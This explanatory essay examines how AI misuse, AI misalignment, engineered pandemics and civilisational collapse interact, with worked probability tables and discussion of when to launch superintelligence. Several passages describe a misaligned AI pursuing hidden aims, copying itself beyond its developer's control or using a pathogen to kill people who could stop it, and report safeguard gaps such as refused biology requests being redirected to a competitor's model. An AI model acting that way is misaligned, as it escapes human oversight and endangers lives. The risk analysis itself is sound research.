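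OpenAI rates the biological and chemical capability of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found no distinct jump in Astra's biological ability over earlier models.

These judgements don't contradict the trial, because developers mostly test what a model knows and can plan, while Hong and colleagues tested how well beginners could do hands-on work. Automation could make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work Astra can do by itself in simulation. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 would be more informative than either the old trial or the new ratings.

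### Misuse is different from misalignment

All these figures concern what AI can do and how people use it. A model that helps a terrorist because he asked is being misused, which is a different danger from a misaligned model pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic assesses the two dangers separately. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known weapons, but judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low even for that model.

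The forecasts therefore show how the risk of an epidemic might depend on AI capability. They don't show whether pandemics and AI misalignment catastrophes tend to happen in the same possible futures. The two are probably somewhat dependent, because very capable AI could be a common cause of both. The next table illustrates this with made-up numbers for terminal catastrophes, assuming a 50 percent chance that AI becomes very capable and no other link between them.

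| | If AI becomes very capable | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misalignment catastrophe | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Terminal pandemic | 6% | 1% | 3.5% |
| At least one of them | 24.8% | 1% | 12.9% |

Here very capable AI makes a terminal pandemic six times as likely, yet the correlation between the two catastrophes is only about 0.05. The value of prevention depends more on whether a measure acts on one danger or both. Suppose that, in the first column, one measure cuts the risk of misalignment from 20 to 18 percent, another cuts the pandemic risk from 6 to 4 percent, and a third does both.

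| What the measure lowers | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 0.94 points |
| Pandemics only | 0.80 points |
| Both | 1.76 points |

An analyst who treated the third measure only as protection against pandemics would miss more than half its value. The link between AI and pandemics lowers the value of work that addresses misalignment alone. If capable AI left the pandemic risk at 1 percent, the first measure would be worth 0.99 points instead of 0.94, because fewer of the worlds it saved would be lost to a pandemic.

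### Which measures lower both risks?

Protecting AI models from theft is the clearest example of a measure that lowers both the risk from misaligned AI and the risk of a pandemic. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can remove its safeguards and use it to design a pathogen. The same defences make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among its measures against misalignment, and *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments, includes it among the measures against biological weapons.

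Other measures are more specialised:

| Measure | Pandemics from AI misuse | AI misalignment catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Lowers | Lowers |
| Independent tests, with power to delay a release | Lowers | Lowers |
| Filters that block dangerous biology | Lowers | Helps only if the AI would use a pathogen |
| Checks on users and DNA orders | Lowers | Helps only if the AI would use a pathogen |
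| Research into detecting hidden aims | Little effect | Lowers |
| Monitoring of AI agents inside the developer | Little effect | Lowers |

This classification is based on how the measures work, since nobody can yet count the catastrophes they prevent. Tests lower both risks only if they cover both. For example, a company could test a model thoroughly for knowledge of viruses and learn nothing about its aims.

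Safeguards are also less dependable in practice than in the forecasters' scenario. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology filters were off for eleven months on traffic from its contractors. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters disabled, rarely refused to help with evading screening. OpenAI fixed this before release, and the versions with full safeguards always refused. The case still matters for the 0.4 percent forecast because it shows how a failure of a model's safeguards could weaken the screening meant to back them up.

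One company's safeguards can also send users to its competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request in May for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible. A filter blocked it, but the platform the researchers used could redirect refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic doesn't consider such cases evidence of an imminent attack, but the cases do suggest that filters would lower the overall risk much more if every leading developer used them.

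### AI for defence

The biological knowledge that makes AI dangerous also helps people defend against pandemics. *EpidemIQs* (2025) reports that a group of AI agents can complete a study of how a disease spreads in less than half an hour, whereas an expert would need at least 38 hours. The system is a proof of concept that doesn't yet use real-world data, so it is weak evidence that AI would save lives in an outbreak.

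Safeguards can hinder defensive work. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's filters to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because they had stopped too much harmless work. The filters still blocked requests in risky fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). To avoid such blocks, biomedical organisations can apply for vetted access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

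Whether AI lowers pandemic risk on balance may depend on which pandemics we count. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes engineered pandemics 50 percent more likely, and that better defences cut the risk of every pandemic by a quarter. The generalists in the tournament gave a 4 percent chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of people by 2100, and a 3.6 percent chance of a natural one. The sum of the two risks would fall from 7.6 to 7.2 percent. But natural pandemics make up almost none of the terminal risk in Ord's list, so the same changes would raise his figure for terminal pandemics from about 3.3 to 3.8 percent.

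### If a misaligned AI used a pathogen

A misaligned AI might use a pathogen to kill people who could stop it. The rule of counting each outcome by its first cause makes this an AI misalignment catastrophe, so it adds nothing to pandemic risk. The forecasts above don't help much in judging how likely this is, because they are about what people would do with AI.

Biological defences would still prevent some of these outcomes. Suppose that AI risk is 10 percent and that a fifth of it involves a pathogen. Defences that worked half the time could lower AI risk by up to one percentage point, in addition to any reduction in pandemic risk. The reduction in AI risk would be smaller if the AI could sometimes switch to another weapon, and zero if it always could. DNA screening and vaccines are therefore more reliable against terrorists, who may have only one plan, than against an AI with many options.

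### What a severe pandemic would do to AI

A severe but survivable pandemic could slow AI development by closing chip factories and reducing investment. It could also speed up development, because employers would have more reason to buy machines that can't fall ill. Governments might neglect AI safety while they dealt with the outbreak, or regulate AI strictly if it had helped somebody create the pathogen. These arguments are only plausible, and they don't settle whether AI risk would rise or fall.

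Covid-19 gives a little evidence that AI development can continue through a pandemic. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of today's models, in May 2020. But Covid-19 killed well under 1 percent of humanity, so it is a poor guide to a pandemic that kills 10 percent.

A pandemic's effect on AI risk, whether it raises or lowers that risk, probably changes the value of preventing pandemics only modestly. If a pandemic had a 10 percent chance of happening and would raise or lower AI risk by 2 percentage points, preventing it would change AI risk by only 0.2 points.

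## Would a collapse of civilisation lower the risk from AI?

Advanced AI depends on chip factories, data centres and a large, steady supply of electricity. People who had lost all three could not build it, so a collapse of civilisation is the clearest case in which one catastrophe makes another less likely. But survivors might rebuild the factories, and their descendants would then face the same danger.

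*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisations, technology, economies and institutions that sustain today's global civilisation. A war or pandemic that left industry standing would not count. A collapse is a survivable catastrophe if people eventually recover, even centuries later, and a terminal one if they never do.

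### Prevention or delay?

A collapse can appear to prevent an AI catastrophe when it only postpones one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is 10 percent without a collapse, that a collapse has a 10 percent chance of happening before anyone builds advanced AI, and that recovery takes 200 years. The risk this century is then zero after a collapse and 9 percent overall, so preventing the collapse would raise this century's AI risk by one percentage point. But if the recovered society also has a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, the collapse has only delayed the risk until after this century.

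A collapse would prevent an AI catastrophe outright only if it were permanent or if the recovered society decided never to build advanced AI. A permanent collapse would only replace one terminal catastrophe with another.

Ladish (2020) thinks a collapse would probably be temporary, with full recovery taking from a few decades to a couple of hundred years. History gives this some support. Europe regained its population about two centuries after the Black Death, and Hiroshima did so within about a decade of the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and the survivors of a global collapse might have nobody to help them.

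In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez distinguishes three ways recovery could fail: extinction within decades, indefinite stagnation, and a dystopia that people cannot escape. In related work on stagnation, Rodriguez considers extreme climate change probably the biggest obstacle to recovery, because temperatures would stay high for hundreds of thousands of years and could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) adds that people have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and minerals.

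Simulations can't yet show how long recovery would take. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models ten possible futures over 1,000 years. After each collapse, a society loses part of its technology, stops growing for some decades and then regains part of its resources. It is active for 38 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the future. The results depend most on how fast the society uses up resources and what fraction it regains after a collapse. Blanco and colleagues chose the recovery times, mostly 40 to 100 years, to fit each story about the future rather than basing them on observation. They also include AI misalignment in a fixed yearly hazard, so the model can't show whether a society that has recovered once would handle AI any better.

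### The society that returns

Survivors of a nuclear war might distrust dangerous technology and insist on testing AI more carefully. But Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that the trauma could make later catastrophes more likely, for example by leading to global totalitarianism, and that AGI could then make the survivors' worse values permanent. The recovered society might also have less time to prepare. If textbooks, chips and copies of AI models survived, people could get from rebuilt industry to advanced AI much faster than the first industrial societies did.

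In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that some moral values could easily have turned out differently. His main example is slavery. The slave trade was still growing and very profitable when Britain abolished it. MacAskill takes seriously a historian's view that abolition might have come decades or centuries later, or never, without one campaign that began mainly among American Quakers.

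If MacAskill is right, a society that rebuilt itself might not return to today's values. He has said elsewhere that the largest long-term effect of a nuclear war might be on the values of the civilisation that returned, rather than on the chance of extinction. A change in values would matter even if the rebuilt society solved the alignment problem, because somebody would still decide what its obedient AI systems did. MacAskill also describes the opposite view, that anyone with such intelligent systems would reason their way to roughly the right moral conclusions, and that it therefore matters much less who builds them first.

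A slow recovery could bring a further danger. MacAskill doubts that technology would stagnate for ever, but he worries that a civilisation could stall for a long time at a level where it can make biological weapons but can't defend against them.

Vasco Grilo distrusts appeals to such knock-on effects. He complains that when analysts look closely at a fairly well-understood danger, such as famine after a nuclear war, they often find less risk than they expected, and the discussion then moves to something vaguer, such as the survivors' values. He also thinks civilisation would very probably recover from a nuclear war, whereas extinction caused by AI would arguably allow no recovery.

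His objection is fair when somebody defends a high estimate by appealing to an unexplained cascade. It is weaker against specific claims, such as the claim that easily mined coal is running out, which geologists can check. The argument about values is much harder to test, and it doesn't establish whether AI risk would be higher or lower after a collapse.

### Resilient foods and AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compared preparing for a collapse of agriculture with work on AI safety. A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could put enough smoke into the air to block sunlight for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food, and by one estimate about 90 percent of those who survived the bombs would starve. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, could be produced with little or no sunlight.

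The study measures value as the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar saves, which is broader than a fall in total risk because it includes partial losses. Denkenberger and colleagues gave each uncertain quantity a range of values and drew from those ranges up to 32,000 times. They did this with two sets of inputs, one based partly on a survey of researchers and one chosen by co-author Anders Sandberg. The table gives the averages for nuclear war.

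| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first three rows shows that each year of being prepared saves about 0.08 percent of humanity's potential in the survey version and 0.007 percent in Sandberg's. The survey version adds 0.12 percent from smaller shocks that cut food production by about a tenth, while Sandberg's adds almost nothing.

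The inputs for AI imply an average loss of about 5.5 percent of humanity's potential. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, that doubling their work would avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes, and that each extra researcher costs $6 million over a career. They compare spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety beyond the first $3 billion.

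The first dollars spent on resilient foods do 400 times as much good as the same money spent on AI safety in the survey version, and 100 times as much in Sandberg's. By the hundred-millionth dollar, these ratios fall to about six and four, respectively. The chance that resilient foods are the better use of that dollar is 84 percent in the survey version and 93 percent in Sandberg's.

These percentages reflect only the uncertainty included in the model. Only eight of the 32 researchers approached answered the survey, and four of them were affiliated with ALLFED, the resilient-foods organisation that ran it. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published three reviews of the study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. One reviewer thought it absurd on its face that $86 million could offset about 40 percent of the harm from a full-scale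 nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low.

Another reviewer asked whether the two halves of the model were independent. The authors had already acknowledged that they were not, since a nuclear war could cause a collapse that stopped anyone from developing AGI. In their reply they mentioned other links, including the use of AI in nuclear command and the number of chip factories a war would destroy. They left these links out because modelling them properly would have taken too much space.

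AGI's arrival could change the result considerably because it would end the usefulness of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology. In Sandberg's version, these foods stay useful for about 75 years. If AGI arrived in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, they would be useful for only about 12 more years. With everything else unchanged, their value relative to AI safety at the hundred-millionth dollar would fall from about 4 times to 0.6 times, making AI safety the better choice. The survey version would change much less because the foods' useful life in it is already short.

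### Which comes first?

A collapse can stop AI only if it comes first, and advanced AI might change the world so much that a later nuclear war never happens. Forecasts that assume no other catastrophe happens are therefore easy to misread. Scott Garrabrant's *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* illustrates this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice. She thinks that AGI and a nuclear war that ends humanity would each, if nothing else interfered, occur at a uniformly random time in the next 100 years. The two dates are independent, but whichever event happens first prevents the other.

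If Alice ignores nuclear war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away. To find her median date given that no nuclear war comes first, she must discard every future in which war comes before AGI. If AGI is due in year 10, war has only a 10 percent chance of coming earlier, so she keeps 90 percent of those futures. If AGI is due in year 90, she keeps only 10 percent. The remaining futures are mostly ones in which AGI arrives early, so her median is now less than 50 years away.

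The chance that AGI has arrived by year t in the remaining futures is

1 − (1 − t/100)²

This reaches one-half at about 29 years. Garrabrant gives 33 years as the median, but that is the mean. Alice's view of AI research is the same in both answers, but the wording of the question brings her median date forward by 21 years.

A reader of the post gives another example, in which someone expects people to land on another planet in 50 years unless a disaster delays them. The worse the possible disaster, the later the expected date, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The expected date then jumps earlier, because the question excludes futures in which a catastrophe happens.

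Garrabrant suggests that Alice instead imagine a possible future and, if it ends in a nuclear war in year 30, replace it with one in which neither AGI nor nuclear war has happened by year 30. She repeats this until AGI comes first. Her median is then 50 years again. It would be simpler to ask her when AGI would arrive if people prevented every other catastrophe. If AGI and nuclear war share causes, such as the pace of technology, she would also need to know whether preventing the catastrophes changes those causes.

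Surveys often contain a condition of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that had researchers assume "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when estimating how soon machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers of 1,714 respondents gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Some respondents may have excluded futures with a major disruption, while others may have imagined those same futures without the disruption. The two readings probably lead to similar forecasts unless respondents thought a major disruption was likely. If Alice gave nuclear war only a 10 percent chance this century, the condition would make her median date just over a year earlier.

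Questions about the chance of an AI catastrophe "given no other catastrophe" are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AGI would arrive at a random time in the next 200 years if nothing stopped it, and that it would have a one-in-five chance of causing a terminal catastrophe. The table shows AI risk this century for two levels of nuclear risk.

| | War certain this century unless AGI comes first | 20% chance of war unless AGI comes first |
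|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 5% | 9% |
| Chance if people prevented the war | 10% | 10% |
| Chance given that no war happens | 20% | 10.6% |

In the first column, the only futures without a war are those in which AGI arrives in time to stop it. AGI therefore arrives in every future without a war, but if people prevented the war, it would arrive in only half of all futures.

The bottom row is the right one for calculating the actual AI risk, which is 20 percent multiplied by the 25 percent chance that no war happens, or 5 percent. But estimating the value of preventing the war requires the middle row, because prevention would leave an AI risk of 10 percent. Using 20 percent instead would understate that value by 10 percentage points. In the second column the error is only 0.6 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any real forecast.

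### Preparing for recovery

An analyst valuing preparation for recovery has to count the AI risk that a recovered society would face, even centuries later. The next table uses made-up numbers: a 10 percent chance of a collapse, an 80 percent chance of recovering from one, and a 10 percent AI risk without a collapse. Total risk covers the whole period until humanity has either got through the arrival of advanced AI or failed to.

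| AI risk after recovery | Total risk after a collapse | Worth of preventing the collapse | Worth of raising the chance of recovery to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 28% | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 36% | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |

Even if the recovered society faced no AI risk, a collapse would double total risk from 10 to 20 percent, because humanity might never recover. If the recovered society would face a higher risk from AI, preventing the collapse becomes more valuable, but helping people recover from it becomes less valuable because more of the societies that recover are later lost to AI.

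If AI risk is very high, a collapse can lower total risk. For example, if AI risk were 50 percent without a collapse and 20 percent after recovery, a collapse would lower total risk from 50 to 36 percent. This does not justify a collapse, which might be permanent and would kill people on a vast scale, a harm that total risk does not count. The lower AI risk after recovery is also only a guess about a society that nobody has seen. People who want more time to make AI safe can argue for slowing its development, which would not require mass deaths.

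The calculation does support preparing for recovery, and for more than restoring food and power. With a 20 percent AI risk after recovery, halving that risk would be worth 0.8 points, as much as raising the chance of recovery from 80 to 90 percent. Ladish likewise suggests that improving the civilisation that follows a disaster may compare well with other uses of effort. He expects government plans to help more than archives of knowledge, because individuals would lack the resources and infrastructure to rebuild. An archive that explained how to make chips but not why AI might be dangerous could speed up recovery while raising the risk afterwards.

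## Would well-aligned AI lower the other risks?

People who safely get through the arrival of advanced AI, whether now or after a recovery, might be better protected from other risks. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, advise on the likely consequences of major decisions and help governments coordinate to avoid war. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that such an AI could devise defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes, or help people settle space so that civilisation would survive if Earth were destroyed.

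### What the protection does to the value of other work

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a terminal AI misalignment catastrophe has a 10 percent chance this century. Suppose also that all other terminal risks total 5 percent without AI's help, but 1 percent if AI goes well.

| | Other risks stay at 5% | Other risks fall to 1% if AI goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| Worth of removing the other risks | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |
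| Worth of solving alignment | 9.5 points | 9.9 points |

Removing the other risks helps only in the 90 percent of futures that AI doesn't destroy. Those risks total just 1 percent in those futures, so removing them is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 percentage points. Assuming independence would give 4.5 percentage points, five times as much. Solving alignment becomes slightly more valuable, because the futures it saves are less likely to be lost to something else. It is then worth 11 times as much as removing every other risk, compared with about twice as much under independence.

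This discount does not apply to catastrophes that strike before such AI exists. If the whole 5 percent came first, removing it would again be worth 4.5 points. Suppose instead that aligned AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, and that the other risks are spread evenly over the next hundred years. Removing them all would then be worth 1.3 points, about 0.5 of which would come from the first 12 years. So a stockpile of protective equipment ready in 2028 may be worth more than a better vaccine programme ready in 2050. Preventing a survivable war before 2038 also keeps its full value if the war would have made AI more dangerous.

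### Risks that accumulate and risks met once

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Nuclear war is a state risk, because each year in which countries keep large arsenals adds to the chance of war. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from a single dangerous change, such as creating the first superintelligence. Waiting doesn't add to a step risk, and lowers it if people use the time to prepare.

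State risks can make it safer to take a dangerous step than to avoid it forever. In the example above, never building advanced AI would leave a 5 percent total risk this century, less than half the 10.9 percent with AI. But if the other risks continued at the same rates in later centuries, the total over three centuries would be 14.3 percent without AI and 12.7 percent with it.

The order in which humanity faces two risks matters only if facing one changes the other. If AI carries a one-time risk of 10 percent and engineered pathogens carry one of 8 percent, and the two are independent, humanity's chance of surviving both is the same in either order. But if aligned AI would cut the pathogen risk to 1 percent, the total risk is 17.2 percent if humanity faces the pathogens first and 10.9 percent if it faces AI first.

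Building AI quickly leaves less time for safety research. In this example, the apparent advantage of building it sooner disappears if hurrying raises the AI risk from 10 percent to more than 16.4 percent. McAleese prefers to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the other dangerous ones. Bostrom calls the general policy differential technological development, which means holding back technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it.

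### How long is it worth waiting?

McAleese compared how delaying superintelligence by a year would raise and lower existential risk. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he found that state risks such as nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters add about 0.003 percentage points a year, or about 1/300 of the reduction from research.

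Other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. McAleese put their combined risk at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's figure for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, only a twelfth of the risk reduction he expected from a year of research. He concluded that some delay would probably lower total risk, but that a delay of centuries might not.

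His result depends on steady progress in alignment, but the last few percentage points of risk may be much harder to remove than the first few. If each year's research removed a fiftieth of the remaining risk, the first year would still lower AI risk by one percentage point. Once the risk had dropped to 4 percent, another year would lower it by only 0.08 points, and further delay would do more harm than good.

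Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a general rule. People should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than the background risk is accumulating. If the launch risk falls at a rate k per year and the background risk is d per year, they should launch when the launch risk reaches

d / (k + d)

In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by a tenth of its value each year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, which is close to what Ord's list implies without AI. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches about 1 percent, which would take 23 years from a starting risk of 10 percent. Total risk would be about 3 percent, including the background risk during the wait, compared with 10 percent for launching at once.

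The rule also shows why governments might launch too early. A government cares about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, then under the rule it should launch once the launch risk fell to 9 percent. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique that cut this risk from 12 to 8 percent could therefore lead the government to launch, when humanity would have done better to wait.

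All these calculations assume that the background risk is small, and the absence of visible aliens gives some reason to doubt this. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, sets out the argument. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign that anyone has colonised space, so some step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it probably isn't a misaligned superintelligence, because one that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. The danger would more likely be something that strikes before AI. However, the hard step may already be behind us, for example if life almost never begins. An AI could also destroy its makers without leaving its planet, and we might then see no sign of it.

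### Growth and spending

Economists have asked the same question about technology in general. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the long-run chance of survival. He also found that if danger rises steeply enough as the economy grows, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

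Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument with a simpler model, in which each level of technology carries some risk each year. Faster progress means less time at each level, so less risk accumulates. It also makes people rich sooner, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In one numerical example, a sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

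The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from introducing new technologies. If people introduce them twice as fast, they are exposed to the danger for half as long. Total risk stays the same if the danger per year doubles, and rises if it more than doubles, as it might if haste made each experiment less careful.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as an argument against slowing down almost anything. This goes too far for AI. The paper's main result assumes that all technologies speed up together, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which only the dangerous technologies speed up, and humanity's chance of long-run survival falls to zero. They also assume that governments choose safety policy well, but as Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a lack of coordination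 could stop a rich society from buying the safety it wants. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, but this finding is about technology as a whole, not AI specifically.

Spending more on safety could lower AI risk without prolonging exposure to the other risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much spending would be justified by the benefit to people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

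Jones calculates a rough lower bound on the ratio of safety spending to consumption by multiplying three numbers: a risk of 1 percent, a value of life equal to 180 years of consumption, and an effectiveness of 0.01, which means that raising spending by 1 percent would lower the risk by 0.01 percent of its size. The result is 1.8 percent. In his full model, optimal spending averages more than 8 percent of GDP, although it is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

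Jones notes that other existential risks would lower these figures, but he expects the effect to be small. In the worked example, the figures would fall by 5 percent if the other risks stayed the same and by 1 percent if aligned AI reduced them.

### Newer work on timing

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom supports much less delay in launching superintelligence than McAleese or Binder. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that aligned superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. An immediate launch would then increase life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent. If the launch can be delayed, he finds that the best wait is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research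 is slow.

The main reason for the difference is that Bostrom counts ordinary deaths. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year, 25 times Binder's background risk of extinction. Using that rate in Binder's formula raises the risk at which to launch from 1 percent to 20 percent. Ordinary deaths don't affect total risk, so Bostrom's waiting times don't show how to minimise it. In his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set that question aside. In the discussion of the post, he also said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

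His account of when to pause is useful on either view. Researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they have the system itself, so he expects very fast progress for the first few weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. A short pause just before launch could therefore remove more risk than an equally long pause now. But the later pause would come at a dangerous time, because AI almost that capable might already have made wars and bioweapons more likely.

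*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the distinction between state and step risks to AI itself. Running a powerful model is a state risk, because the danger lasts as long as the model runs, while training a stronger one is a step risk. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds to the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. A delay therefore helps only if safety researchers make good use of the extra time.

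Gan's scenario uses judgements from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and they have a 75 percent chance of losing control of it. They can delay for about 12 months before a rival catches up. In one plan, a developer first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows the original path using a smaller share of its growing supply. This cuts the risk to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

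The plan works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both Gan's monthly limit on risk and the 12-month deadline. The other risks hardly matter by comparison, because at 0.1 percent a year they would add a tenth of a percentage point during a year's delay, while the plan removes 67 points of AI risk. They would matter more if the delay made a war likely, or if the delay never ended, since 0.1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent risk over a thousand years. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a pause makes lasting stagnation more likely.

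### Reasons to doubt the protection

An AI that does what its makers intend will protect humanity only if they want it to. Two rival governments could each use a perfectly obedient AI to fight the other. An AI that follows instructions faithfully would also be useful to a terrorist.

Aligned AI could also produce weapons faster than defences. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress compressed into a decade. The last century's inventions included penicillin, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb. Some defences can't speed up as much as research. Bostrom notes that new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for either.

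The next table repeats the worked example with different outcomes for the other risks. AI risk is still 10 percent.

| Other risks if AI goes well | Total risk | Worth of removing the other risks | Worth of solving alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 3% | 12.7% | 2.7 points | 9.7 points |
| 5% | 14.5% | 4.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 8% | 17.2% | 7.2 points | 9.2 points |

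If aligned AI made the other dangers worse, as in the bottom row, work on them would be worth eight times as much as in the top row, but solving alignment would lose less than a tenth of its value. Uncertainty about how much aligned AI would protect against the other dangers therefore matters much more to people deciding whether to work on pandemics or war than to people already working on alignment.

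Natural disasters contribute very little to the argument because the risk from them is already low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity, or about 0.01 percent per century, so even perfect protection against them could not lower total risk by more than that.

Vasco Grilo also thinks the other risks are far lower than Ord does. He puts the chance that nuclear war causes extinction at about 6 in a trillion per year, less than a millionth of the yearly rate implied by Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe. He thinks a repeat of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs would have only a 0.05 percent chance of being an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable. If all the other risks were this small, aligned AI would have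 almost nothing to protect humanity from, and waiting for safer AI would add almost nothing to total risk.

Ord's estimates cover more than extinction, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Nuclear war and asteroids also make up little of the total risk Ord estimates. Nearly all of the non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics and other new technologies, where AI could help attackers as well as defenders.

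## Can dependence be estimated for events that have never happened?

Even medical records of millions of deaths can't show how strongly heart disease and cancer depend on each other. When one disease kills someone, we can't observe when the other would have. Statisticians call such causes of death competing risks. The same problem would apply to two terminal catastrophes, neither of which has ever happened.

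### What death records can't show

*Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2004) gives an example in which 15 percent of people have died of heart disease by age 60 and 10 percent of cancer. If doctors had eliminated heart disease, the number of people alive at 60 would depend on how many of its victims would have died of cancer instead.

| Heart disease victims who would have died of cancer by 60 | Alive at 60 without heart disease | Gain from eliminating it |
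|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 15 points |
| About 1 in 17 (independence) | 89% | 14 points |
| All | 75% | 0 points |

The middle row assumes that the ratio between the two death rates is the same at every age. The death records are identical in all three rows, so they can't be used to tell whether eliminating heart disease would save 15 percent of the population or no one.

More detailed records would not help. Building on work by David Cox, Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that a model in which the diseases are independent can reproduce any set of such records. The model uses the rate at which each disease kills people still alive at each age, and assumes that the two diseases act independently. It produces the right number of deaths from each disease at every age, even if the real diseases are strongly dependent.

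A good fit is therefore not evidence of independence. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the true chance of surviving to age 10 (in arbitrary units) with only the first disease present is 37 percent, but an error-free calculation that wrongly assumes independence gives 14 percent.

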